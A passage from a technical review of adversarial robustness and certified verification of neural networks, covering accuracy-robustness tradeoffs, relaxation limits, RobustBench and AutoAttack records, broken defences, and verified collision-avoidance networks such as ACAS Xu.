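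The average of all the weak features is much more reliable, because most of the noise cancels. Its mean is 0.03 times the label and its standard deviation is 1/√d = 0.01, so its sign is wrong only if noise shifts it more than three standard deviations toward the wrong sign. A classifier that uses this sign is 99.87% accurate. But an attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can move the mean from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, and the reverse when it is −1. Accuracy then drops to 0.13%. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

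No way of combining the features avoids the conflict. Let p be the probability that the strong feature is right. If a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, then against ℓ∞ attacks with a radius of at least 2η,

robust accuracy ≤ δ·p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier with 95% standard accuracy can also have 95% robust accuracy.

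The bound holds because the attack makes two situations look alike. Suppose the strong feature is +1 and the weak features point towards −1. Without an attack, this pattern usually means the true label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which happens in 5% of examples with that label. Under attack, the same pattern appears in 95% of examples with the label +1, because the strong feature is right and the attacker has reversed the weak ones. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so it must give the same answer in both. For each point of standard accuracy it loses by following the strong feature, it can gain up to 19 points of robust accuracy.

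This loss of accuracy comes from the task itself. More data would not prevent it, because the bound applies even to a classifier that knows the exact distribution of examples. The loss does depend on the radius. An attacker limited to changes of 0.01 would reduce the averaging classifier's accuracy only to 97.7%.

It is harder to establish whether photographs resemble this task. Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier for MNIST gives weight to pixels only weakly related to the digit, while a robust one ignores them. They also found that adversarial training raised standard accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when they used the full datasets. These findings fit the theory but do not prove that the loss is unavoidable on real images.

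### How far apart real classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness is avoidable. In four common datasets, they measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances.

| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual radius |
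|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

For the last two datasets, they set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images.

They also prove that if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every input correctly and keeps the right label under every change up to r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A change of up to r leaves an input within r of its own class and at least r from every other class. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual radius of 8/255.

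In Tsipras and colleagues' task, by contrast, the classes overlap because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features follow bell curves, which extend without limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

Their theorem requires every image that could occur to be well separated from those of other classes, but they measured separation only within the datasets, as they acknowledge. The classifier in the proof also has to know every member of each class, which would make a classifier unnecessary in practice. A new image may be far from all the training images, and no closer to those of its own class than to those of other classes. So the result removes one argument that the loss of accuracy is inevitable, but it doesn't show that anyone can learn an accurate and robust classifier from the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

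In their experiments, learning was indeed the difficulty. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood a PGD attack on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of test images. They then tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. With another robust training method, TRADES, dropout narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 42.7 to 26.5 points, and raised test accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%. Accuracy on unaltered test images stayed near 85%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary training.

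### A ceiling from uncertain labels

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, take the opposite view, that real classes overlap. A photograph loses information, so a picture that looks like a cat may show a dog from behind. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which knows the exact probability of each label for every input. If 90% of pictures that look a certain way show cats and 10% show dogs, this classifier answers "cat" and is wrong on 10% of them.

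A robust classifier has to extend each input's label to the whole perturbation set around it. Zhang and Sun treat this as blurring the classes, replacing the density of each class at a point with its average over the surrounding perturbation set. They prove that blurring never reduces the Bayes error. On Chan, an artificial dataset with two features, blurring raised this error from 5.39% to 9.66% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15. They also knew the exact distribution of another such dataset, Moons, and calculated that certified accuracy on it could not exceed 85.72%, while certified training reached 84.24%.

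For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they calculated a ceiling of 67.49%, compared with 62.84% for the best result they list from 2023. Kaulen's network for the 2026 competition has since reached 66.04%. If the ceiling is correct, certified training would be close to its limit at this radius.

That conclusion depends on an estimate that is hard to trust. Nobody knows the true distribution of CIFAR-10 pictures, so Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each known picture and adds up the bumps. The closest training pictures with different labels are 0.212 apart, 27 times the radius of 2/255, so spreading each picture's probability over that radius would produce no overlap between classes. The overlap must come from the bumps, so the ceiling depends on their width. With 3,072 colour values per picture and only 5,000 training pictures per class, there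 is little evidence for any particular width.

Zhang and Sun answer the separation argument by pointing to a relabelled version of CIFAR-10, in which people disagreed about more than a third of the pictures. Some of those pictures are surely ambiguous, but one careless answer can create a disagreement, so the disagreement rate is weak evidence for as much overlap between classes as their argument requires.

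Their formula can also set the ceiling too low when the distribution is known. Suppose a single feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in one class and from 1.22 to 2.22 in the other, and ε = 0.1. A cut-off at 1.11 classifies every example correctly, even after any permitted change. The formula still gives an unavoidable error of 1.6%, because it counts errors on the blurred classes, which extend up to 1.1 and down to 1.12, rather than on the original classes.

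Measured results give more reason to doubt the ceiling. De Palma's adversarially trained network kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, nearly six points above the ceiling. AutoAttack may have missed some adversarial examples, but for the ceiling to hold, it must have missed them for about one in 13 of the pictures the network still classified correctly. The verifier also timed out on 658 pictures for Kaulen's network, and if the network is robust on at least 146 of them, its true robust accuracy exceeds the ceiling. Zhang and Sun's estimates of the ordinary Bayes error also look too high. They range from 3.1% to 5.2% for two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), yet the classifier in the patch experiments of Xiang and colleagues has an error of only 1.0% on CIFAR-10.

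Label uncertainty limits robustness wherever it exists, and this limit is inherent to the task. But 67.49% is probably not the true limit for CIFAR-10.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove an upper bound on how far a robust classifier can be from the best possible ordinary one. They consider two classes and a family of classifiers flexible enough to take complicated shapes. The distance is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the ordinary classifier is regular enough. This distance is measured in the input space, so it doesn't translate directly into percentage points of accuracy. A small shift of the boundary could still mislabel many pictures if many lie close to it. Even so, the result suggests that some of the conflict between robustness and accuracy in earlier theorems came from considering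 only simple classifiers.

### More data and larger networks

Even when a robust classifier exists, finding it may take more examples than finding an accurate one. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a linear problem in 2018, and Yang and colleagues cite the result as a possible reason for low robustness.

A similar problem shows how this happens. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. A simple learning method flips the sign of the examples labelled −1, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the classifier's weights. After one example, the weights are mostly noise, but the random errors largely cancel and the classifier is more than 99.9% accurate on new examples. If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.5, however, they can push each feature against its weight, so the effects of the random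 weights add up instead of cancelling, and robust accuracy is close to zero. After ten examples, the noise in the weights is about a third as large, and robust accuracy is above 99%. Equal weights on all the features would withstand this attack almost perfectly, so a robust classifier exists, but one example is not enough to find it.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) contains a more general result about learning speed. For a certain range of attack radii, no method can learn at the best possible rate on unaltered inputs and also at the best possible rate on attacked ones, if both rates have to hold for every problem in a broad family. The result is hard to apply to photographs, because the rates in this theory are extremely slow when there are many features. The ordinary error, beyond the Bayes error, shrinks in proportion to

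n^(−β(1 + α)/(2β + d)),

where n is the number of examples, d the number of features, β a measure of how smoothly the label probabilities vary, and α a measure of how rare ambiguous inputs are. With β = 1, α = 0.5 and only ten features, halving this error takes 256 times as many examples. Networks learn from pictures with thousands of features, so pictures must have structure that makes them much easier than the worst case.

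Guarantees may also require larger networks. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that a network that fits noisy training data with an error below the noise level can be smooth only if it is large. With n examples, d features and p parameters, its Lipschitz constant must be at least roughly √(nd/p). A smooth fit therefore takes about nd parameters, compared with about n for fitting the data at all. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A network with 1.5 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, so its certified radius for a given lead would be at most about a tenth of what a constant of 1 allows.

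The theorem assumes that the data spread out in all d directions, somewhat like a high-dimensional bell curve. Pictures probably vary in far fewer directions, so 154 million is likely too high. Size alone is also not enough. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy fell until they added generated images to the training data. Still, developers who can afford more data and larger models can make up for these shortages without giving up accuracy.

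### What interval arithmetic cannot prove

If a proof method fails to prove that an accurate network is robust, even though it is, certified training moves towards a less accurate network whose robustness is easier to prove.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows such a weakness with just three points on a line. When the regions around neighbouring points are large enough to meet, interval arithmetic cannot prove that a ReLU network of any size or shape is robust over every required interval.

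A stronger result holds for networks with one hidden layer. When points with alternating labels are spaced two units apart, the largest possible robustness radius is 1. For any smaller radius r, there is always a one-hidden-layer network that is robust on all the points. But interval arithmetic can't certify any such network if there are at least 2/r + 5 points, with 2/r rounded up. At r = 0.5, the threshold is nine points.

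The two-ReLU network from earlier sections, y = 1.5 − |x|, has the same problem. Mirman and colleagues also proved that no ReLU network that computes |x| has exact interval bounds on every range of inputs, so rewriting the network can't fix the problem.

The theorems of Mirman and colleagues don't alone explain the gap between certified and standard accuracy, though they are presented as an explanation. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 proof that a ReLU network with nearly exact interval bounds can closely approximate any continuous function. The three-point theorem requires regions that meet, and at 8/255 the perturbation sets of differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are far from meeting. A deep network that interval arithmetic could certify may therefore exist, but it might be enormous, and nobody knows how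 to train one.

### Bounds on one ReLU at a time

Linear relaxation is tighter, but it also has a limit. The tightest region bounded by straight lines around a single undecided ReLU is a triangle, in which the output is at least 0, at least the ReLU's input, and at most the line joining the two ends of the curve. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the fast linear verifiers of the time could do no better than this triangle. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds it allows for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. Even those bounds did little to narrow the gap between what verifiers could prove and what PGD attacks could break.

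The larger of two numbers is enough to show the problem. A network can compute it as

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

With a and b between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1. The triangle gives ReLU(a − b) ≤ (a − b + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is (a + b + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5. Baader and colleagues prove that no ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs. This is surprising because the function never decreases as a or b increases, so its exact maximum over a box is its value at one corner. The triangle does much better for functions of a single input, and can be exact for every convex one.

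The triangle bound is inexact here because it uses only the difference a − b, not b itself. Since a and b are both at most 1, ReLU(a − b) ≤ 1 − b. Adding b to both sides gives max(a, b) ≤ 1, which is exact. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced inequalities that use a neuron's separate inputs in this way, and the resulting fast verifier beat the best possible triangle bounds in experiments.

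### Relaxations over several neurons

A verifier can also bound several ReLUs jointly, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even these bounds are not always exact. In their example, a layer's two outputs, u₁ and u₂, can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). The verifier bounds the outputs with a convex region, which must include the midpoint because it contains the other two points. The next layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 at every reachable point but 0 at (1, 1). The verifier can therefore prove only that the output is at least 0.

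Scaling up the last layer can make the error arbitrarily large. A verifier that analyses several layers together still has this problem unless it analyses the whole network at once, because someone can separate the network's two halves by inserting layers that do nothing.

Every ReLU network has an equivalent network whose output the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. The construction isn't a practical method, because it adds a layer that clips the output to its true range, and finding that range is already the verification problem. Still, it shows that requiring a proof by this relaxation need not restrict which functions a network can compute, whereas requiring one by the triangle relaxation does.

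Multi-neuron bounds can also help branch and bound, which is complete and so can overcome all these barriers given enough time. Mao and colleagues prove that branch and bound never has to split the problem into more pieces with the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron one, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. However, each piece takes more computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes a compromise that computes joint bounds for only a small, heuristically chosen set of neurons.

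Bounds that work better for verification may still be worse for training. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) traces this to two properties, continuity and sensitivity. CROWN's bounds are not continuous, because it usually chooses the slope of a ReLU's lower line by which side of zero has the longer range. If the input runs from −1.01 to 1, the slope is 0, and if it runs from −0.99 to 1, the slope is 1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the lower limit at the left end from 0 to −0.99. Another relaxation, DeepZ, is continuous, but in the experiments it was very sensitive to changes in the weights from early in training. Only interval bounds combine continuity with low sensitivity, which helps explain why developers use them even though they are loose. The resulting loss of accuracy comes from the search for good weights, so a better training method could reduce it.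 Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron bounds, but they leave practical algorithms to future work.

### Noise in high dimensions

Randomized smoothing avoids relaxations but handles ℓ∞ changes poorly. Its certificates cover ℓ2 distance, so covering an ℓ∞ box of radius ε requires an ℓ2 radius of ε√d, where d is the number of input values. For ε = 8/255, that is 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 12.2 for a 224 by 224 colour picture. With 100,000 votes, the largest certifiable radius is 3.81σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The larger picture would therefore need a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a colour value. On CIFAR-10, the dual method's certified accuracy of 8.83% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 also holds at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, where certified training reaches about 35%.

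Other kinds of noise don't solve this. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that if the guarantee has to hold for every base classifier, the noise on almost every pixel must grow at least in proportion to ε√d. This limit comes from treating the model as a black box, and a method that also uses the network's weights can avoid it.

### How much of the gap the theorems explain

None of these theorems rules out a CIFAR-10 classifier that is both 95% accurate and robust at 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues used an artificial task, and the Bayes-error ceiling depends on an uncertain estimate. The limits on proof methods are firmer, but they apply only to particular methods.

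The CIFAR-10 results in *CTBENCH* at 8/255 suggest how much accuracy is lost to robustness and how much to proving it. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 12.6 points. It involves no proofs, so this loss must come from the data, the network or the training. MTL-IBP lost another 24.4 points, but both networks had about 36% accuracy under attack, so the additional loss seems to come almost entirely from making robustness provable. The limits of interval arithmetic may explain this second loss, but no theorem predicts its size. There is also no theorem that explains why SortNet, which doesn't use ReLUs, has a certified accuracy about five points higher than the best ReLU networks at 8/255 but much lower at 2/255.

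The first loss is harder to explain. If Yang and colleagues are right, it should shrink with better training and more data. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, found that the most recent robust models come closer to ordinary accuracy than early ones did, but the difference is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100. That trend is better explained by too little data or models that are too small than by an unavoidable trade-off, but some of the loss may still be permanent.

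## Benchmark records and the explanations for the gap

The best published scores for standard accuracy are easy to compare, because everyone counts correct labels on the same test images. Scores for accuracy under attack also depend on the attack, and until about 2020 most researchers chose the attack used to test their own defence.

### RobustBench and AutoAttack

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that started in 2020, tests every network with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third searches for the nearest point at which the label changes. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the network's outputs. A test image counts as robust only if the network labels it correctly under each of the four attacks.

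The mixture matters because a defence can defeat PGD without making the network robust. PGD follows the slope of the network's error. If a network rounds its internal values to whole numbers, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the output unchanged, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, and a random search may find them.

AutoAttack's four attacks can miss the weakness of an unusual design, so RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy reached with any attack. That figure determines first place on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. As of April 2026, the leader is a 2024 network by Brian Bartoldson and others, with 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under attack. MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to the same network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that operation lowers this to 73.10%.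 *VanillaBench* uses only the AutoAttack figures and therefore ranks MeanSparse first.

### The records since 2018

These are the best CIFAR-10 results up to each year. Both certified columns exclude networks trained on extra images, and a dash means no comparable figure is at hand.

| Up to | Standard | Attacked, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Certified, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Certified, ℓ2 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | at least 96.0% | 44.04% | – | – |
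| 2020 | 99.50% | 65.87% | 32.24% | – |
| 2022 | 99.50% | 66.56% | 40.39% | 64.4% |
| 2024 | 99.50% | 73.71% | 40.39% | 69.8% |
| 2026 | 99.50% | 73.71% | 40.39% | 73.2% |

The standard figures come from *VanillaBench*. Its yearly list gives 93.57% for 2018, which must be too low, because it also gives 96.0% for a network published in 2016. The attacked figures and the certified figure for 2020 come from RobustBench. The 2020 certified figure belongs to the only network on the leaderboard with a proof, and others of the time may have done slightly better. SortNet, from 2022, still has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in the comparison that Melis and colleagues published in June 2026. The last column covers only Lipschitz networks and comes from Hu and colleagues.

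Since 2018, standard error has fallen by a factor of eight, from 4% to 0.5%, while attacked error has roughly halved, from 56% to 26%. Comparing errors is fairer than comparing gains in accuracy, which were almost 30 percentage points under attack and 3.5 on the standard measure, because standard accuracy had very little room left to improve. Certified error at 8/255 fell only from 68% to 60%, all of it before 2023. Certified accuracy at the much smaller ℓ2 radius is still improving.

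The ImageNet records are harder to line up:

| Up to | Standard | Attacked, ℓ∞ 4/255 (RobustBench) | Certified, ℓ2 radius 1, smoothing | Certified, ℓ2 radius 1, Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 87.54% | – | 37% | – |
| 2022 | 91.00% | – | 54.3% | – |
| 2023 | 91.00% | 59.56% | 54.3% | 14.2% |
| 2024 | 91.00% | 62.12% | 54.3% | 14.2% |
| 2026 | 91.00% | 62.12% | 54.3% | 22.4% |

The smoothing figures come from Cohen and colleagues and from Carlini and colleagues, and later methods may have beaten them. RobustBench is also incomplete. It omits a 2024 result from Zeyu Wang and others, who reported about 71% accuracy under attack at the same radius after adversarial training on about a billion images from the web.

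The attacked and certified columns for ImageNet cannot be compared at all, because an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 can change a 224 by 224 colour image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 6.1, while the smoothing results of Carlini and colleagues stop at an ℓ2 radius of 3.

Adversarially trained networks have been catching up with ordinary networks on unaltered ImageNet pictures. According to *VanillaBench*, their mean standard accuracy rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, which cut the gap to the best ordinary network from 25 points to under 14. Part of the gap comes from the weaker designs that defence researchers often use, rather than from robustness. Over all 30 robust ImageNet networks, the average gap is 17.88 points against the best ordinary network but 8.52 against an ordinary network of the same design. On CIFAR-10, the same comparison reduces the gap from 12.01 to 7.59 points. About half of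 the design matches across all the datasets are approximate.

### What the records leave out

No single network holds all these records. Nobody has built one with both 99.5% standard accuracy and 40% certified accuracy, though the two figures share a row in the CIFAR-10 table. RobustBench's reference network with ordinary training has 94.78% standard accuracy and 0.0% attacked accuracy. The network with the highest attacked accuracy has no known certificates, and SortNet, which holds the certified record, labels only 54.84% of unaltered pictures correctly.

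The radii are conventions, and researchers keep using 8/255 because earlier papers did. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy changes with the choice of norm and radius. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the record accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 80.53% in late 2020 to 87.28% in 2024, and Carlini and colleagues certified 63.8% with smoothing. That gap is about 23 points, compared with 33 at ℓ∞ 8/255. In 2020, RobustBench listed security as one of several uses for studying such small, uniform changes, along with transfer learning, interpretability and training image generators. It did not claim that real attackers stay within these limits.

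Headline scores on other benchmarks have risen much faster. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which a model has to work out a rule from a few examples, scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. Nobody alters these puzzles to mislead the model, and the score is an average over a fixed set, so it belongs with standard accuracy and can't be compared point for point with either kind of robustness.

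### Defences that broke

One explanation for slow progress is that much of the reported progress was not real. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences without formal proofs from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradient that attacks follow, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. Two years later Tramèr, Carlini and others broke thirteen more, even though their designers had already tested them against attacks adapted to each defence.

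*RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, cites a large study in which almost every defence was less robust under AutoAttack than originally reported. Four defences on the current list have an accuracy of 1.35% or less under attack, and two of those appeared at major conferences. The accuracy of another, k-Winners-Take-All, fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% under 30 runs of Square Attack. Of the 98 defences listed, 19 rank below an adversarially trained network from 2018, even though they were published later. Some of those 19 aimed at faster training, smaller networks or proofs rather than a record, so not all of them are failures.

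MeanSparse shows that AutoAttack can still overstate robustness. Its developers also added their operation to a 2023 network that had 71.07% accuracy under attack. With the operation, accuracy was 72.08% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of one point, but 68.94% under the adapted attack, which is lower than the original network's figure.

Researchers wasted a great deal of work on defences that new attacks later broke. By late 2020 there were more than 2,000 papers on the subject, and RobustBench's organisers wrote that it was still unclear which approaches worked. The wasted work helps explain why accuracy under attack rose slowly, but it can't explain the figures in the certified columns, because a new attack can't break a valid certificate.

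The evaluation problem may be getting worse. Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr argued in a 2025 position paper that the field made slow progress even on small changes to images, and has now moved to language models, where problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. The permitted changes to an image can be defined in one line of mathematics and a wrong label is easy to recognise, but people disagree about which prompts a chatbot's attacker may use and which answers count as failures. Researchers needed years to work out which defences worked for image classifiers, so they seem unlikely to find out quickly for language models.

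### More data and larger networks

A second explanation is that more data and computing power, which account for much of the rise in standard accuracy, improve robustness less. The evidence supports only part of this explanation. Each row below compares similar networks before and after one change.

| Change | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training images, same network design, 2020 | 85.29% to 91.10% | attacked, ℓ∞ 8/255: 57.14% to 65.87% |
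| Larger network, 100 million generated images in both cases, 2021 | 87.35% to 88.74% | attacked, ℓ∞ 8/255: 58.50% to 66.10% |
| Generated images added, LipNeXt with 256 million parameters | 85.0% to 88.2% | certified, ℓ2 108/255: 43.3% to 54.9% |
| LipNeXt enlarged to 512 million parameters, with generated images | 88.2% to 92.7% | certified, ℓ2 108/255: 54.9% to 55.8% |

Extra images raised robust accuracy more than standard accuracy in both comparisons. A larger network also raised accuracy under attack more than standard accuracy. The explanation holds only in the last row, where the network grew and the measure was certified accuracy. The first two rows come from RobustBench and the others from Hu and colleagues.

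At ℓ∞ 8/255, extra images seem to raise certified accuracy much less. Thomas Altstidl and others reported in 2023 that training on generated images raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.39 points at that radius and by 3.95 points at ℓ2 36/255. Gains of this size would not close a gap of 33 points.

Better methods have mattered as well. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) reports that the record accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, for networks trained without additional data, rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 61.10% in 2022. The last gain came from a better network design with 147 million parameters, fewer than its predecessor's 267 million. The quality of generated training images also seems to matter more than their number. One network design reached 66.10% with 100 million generated images in 2021 and 70.69% with 50 million from a better generator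 in 2023, though other details of the training may have differed.

Bartoldson and others fitted scaling laws, which relate accuracy under attack to network size, the amount of training data and the quality of the generated images. The curves showed that earlier record-holders had used computing power inefficiently. By choosing better sizes, the researchers could match the previous record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less in use. They then set the current record.

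They also predicted that attacked accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%, so scaling alone can't improve it dramatically with any practical amount of compute. People who labelled the attacked images also levelled off near 90%, because some of the images no longer showed what their original label claimed. If that is right, about ten of the 26 points between the leader and a perfect score are unattainable, and the conventional limit of 8/255 is large enough to change what some of these tiny pictures show. The predicted plateau is uncertain because it lies far beyond the largest network anyone has trained.

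No entry on RobustBench has beaten 73.71% since 2024. This fits the prediction, but *VanillaBench* notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from that year, so the stall may be partly due to fewer people submitting networks.

### The cost of computing bounds

Proofs also take computation that ordinary training does not need. In a 2020 survey, Li and colleagues compare how computation time grows for a network with l layers of w neurons each. Interval bounds take time proportional to l·w², as does an ordinary run of the network, so doubling the width quadruples the time. Linear bounds take time proportional to l·w³, so doubling the width multiplies the time by eight. The time for exact methods can grow as 2^(l·w). When the survey was written, exact methods worked on networks for MNIST or CIFAR-10, interval and linear bounds worked on networks for TinyImageNet, and only smoothing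 worked on networks for ImageNet.

This limits certified training to small networks, and their size may explain more of the gap than the need for proofs. Melis and colleagues trained a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 on attacked images, without trying to make its robustness provable, and its attacked accuracy at 8/255 was 41.99%. Their best certified network of the same design reached a certified accuracy of 35.84%. RobustBench's leader scores almost 38 points higher than the certified network, but it also scores 32 points higher than the adversarially trained seven-layer network, which has no proof either. The leader is much larger and learned from 300 million generated images. Nobody knows how much of its advantage would remain if a network of that size could be made provable.

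Certifying a Lipschitz network's prediction takes only one ordinary run, so these networks can test whether the computation needed for proofs is the main obstacle to accuracy. Even the largest version of LipNeXt, when trained for an ℓ2 radius of 1, labels only 41.0% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. The rules that keep the Lipschitz constant at 1 therefore appear to limit accuracy more than the computation does. Hu and colleagues had to leave out attention, the central operation in transformers, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

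These rules have also made training slower. Ordinary networks train in 16-bit arithmetic, which is fast and saves memory. Hu and colleagues found that LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format, and that BRONet depends on complex numbers, which the main software libraries handle only at higher precision. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic without trouble, so at least this limitation was an engineering problem.

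### What laboratories and buyers reward

The last explanation is that average scores have improved faster because people pay for them. The evidence is indirect. Robustness had been the subject of 2,000 papers by 2020, but the work on proofs uses modest resources. Ladner and colleagues published their competition's evaluation software partly because renting machines for every entrant had become expensive, and each of those machines has at most one graphics processor. Hu and colleagues trained their largest network on two machines with eight processors each.

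*VanillaBench* looks at the question from the buyer's side. A buyer might accept a loss of two points of standard accuracy in exchange for protection against attacks, but a loss of ten might make the model unusable. Most papers on defences don't report how much standard accuracy is lost.

A small calculation suggests that buyers may not be making a mistake. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of a classifier's inputs and the buyer simply wants as few errors as possible. Take an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that is right on 99.5% of unaltered images and on none of the altered ones. RobustBench's leader loses 5.82 points on the unaltered images and gains 73.71 on the altered ones, so it makes fewer errors only if

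73.71·q > 5.82·(1 − q), which means q > 7.3%.

For SortNet, counting only the accuracy that its certificates guarantee, q would have to exceed 52.5%. Few services face attacks on one input in fourteen, let alone on half of them. For most services the ordinary network is the better product, and a shift in research interests would not change that until robust networks lose less accuracy.

The calculation assumes that all errors are equally bad and that the attacker's share of the inputs stays small. Neither assumption is safe for a car's braking system, where one wrong label can matter more than thousands of harmless errors and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

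## Learned models that have been verified for a task

The learned models with the most useful proofs are mostly small controllers and estimators, not the image classifiers on robustness leaderboards. In the table, "proved" means researchers completed a proof. "Task" means the 2026 verification competition gave verifiers the property to prove or refute, so the property may not hold in some instances.

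| Model | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Share of the input space | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advice, one network at a time | 13,305 in each of 45 networks | 5 | Proved: acceptable advice in stated situations | at most 0.05% per property | early prototype |
| ACAS Xu with rounded readings, whole encounter | the same networks | 5 | Proved: no near-collision under ideal conditions | the top 18% of the aircraft's own speed range, all of the other ranges | research version of the prototype |
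| HCAS and VCAS, simplified collision avoidance | roughly 6,000 to 42,000 per network | 3 and 4 | Proved: same advice as a reference table | every grid point, nothing in between | proof of concept |
| Collins Aerospace lifetime estimator | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Task: estimate is stable, monotonic or within a range | regions around test readings, some stated ranges | example for future avionics |
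| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | Task: the drone moves towards its target state | ring-shaped parts of a stability region | research benchmark |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Task: safe states stay safe | all of a bounded state space | research benchmark |
| Database and video-streaming estimators | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | Task: limited error, or monotonic output | stated intervals | research benchmark |
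| Indoor camera classifier | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Task: same label after a tiny camera movement | one camera position per proof | research benchmark |

The last column follows the developers' own descriptions, none of which is of a product in service.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

All large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns of mid-air collisions. ACAS X is a family of planned successors, and its ACAS Xu version tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its developers calculated the best advice for each combination of readings in advance and stored the results in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this table takes more than 2 gigabytes of memory, while 45 neural networks can replace it in less than 3 megabytes. The saving matters because a current flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the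 Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The choice of network depends on the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). The network scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

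Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties and checked each on the networks it applied to. The shares below are calculated as if every combination of readings in the operating range were equally likely. The times are totals over all the networks for which the verifier reached an answer.

| Property | Requirement | Share of a network's input space | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores well | 0.02% | proved for 41 networks, 4 undecided | 4.6 days |
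| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 0.02% | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: some turn | 1 in 40 million | proved for 42 | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead and flying away more slowly: some turn | zero, because one reading has a single value | proved for 42 | 3.5 hours |
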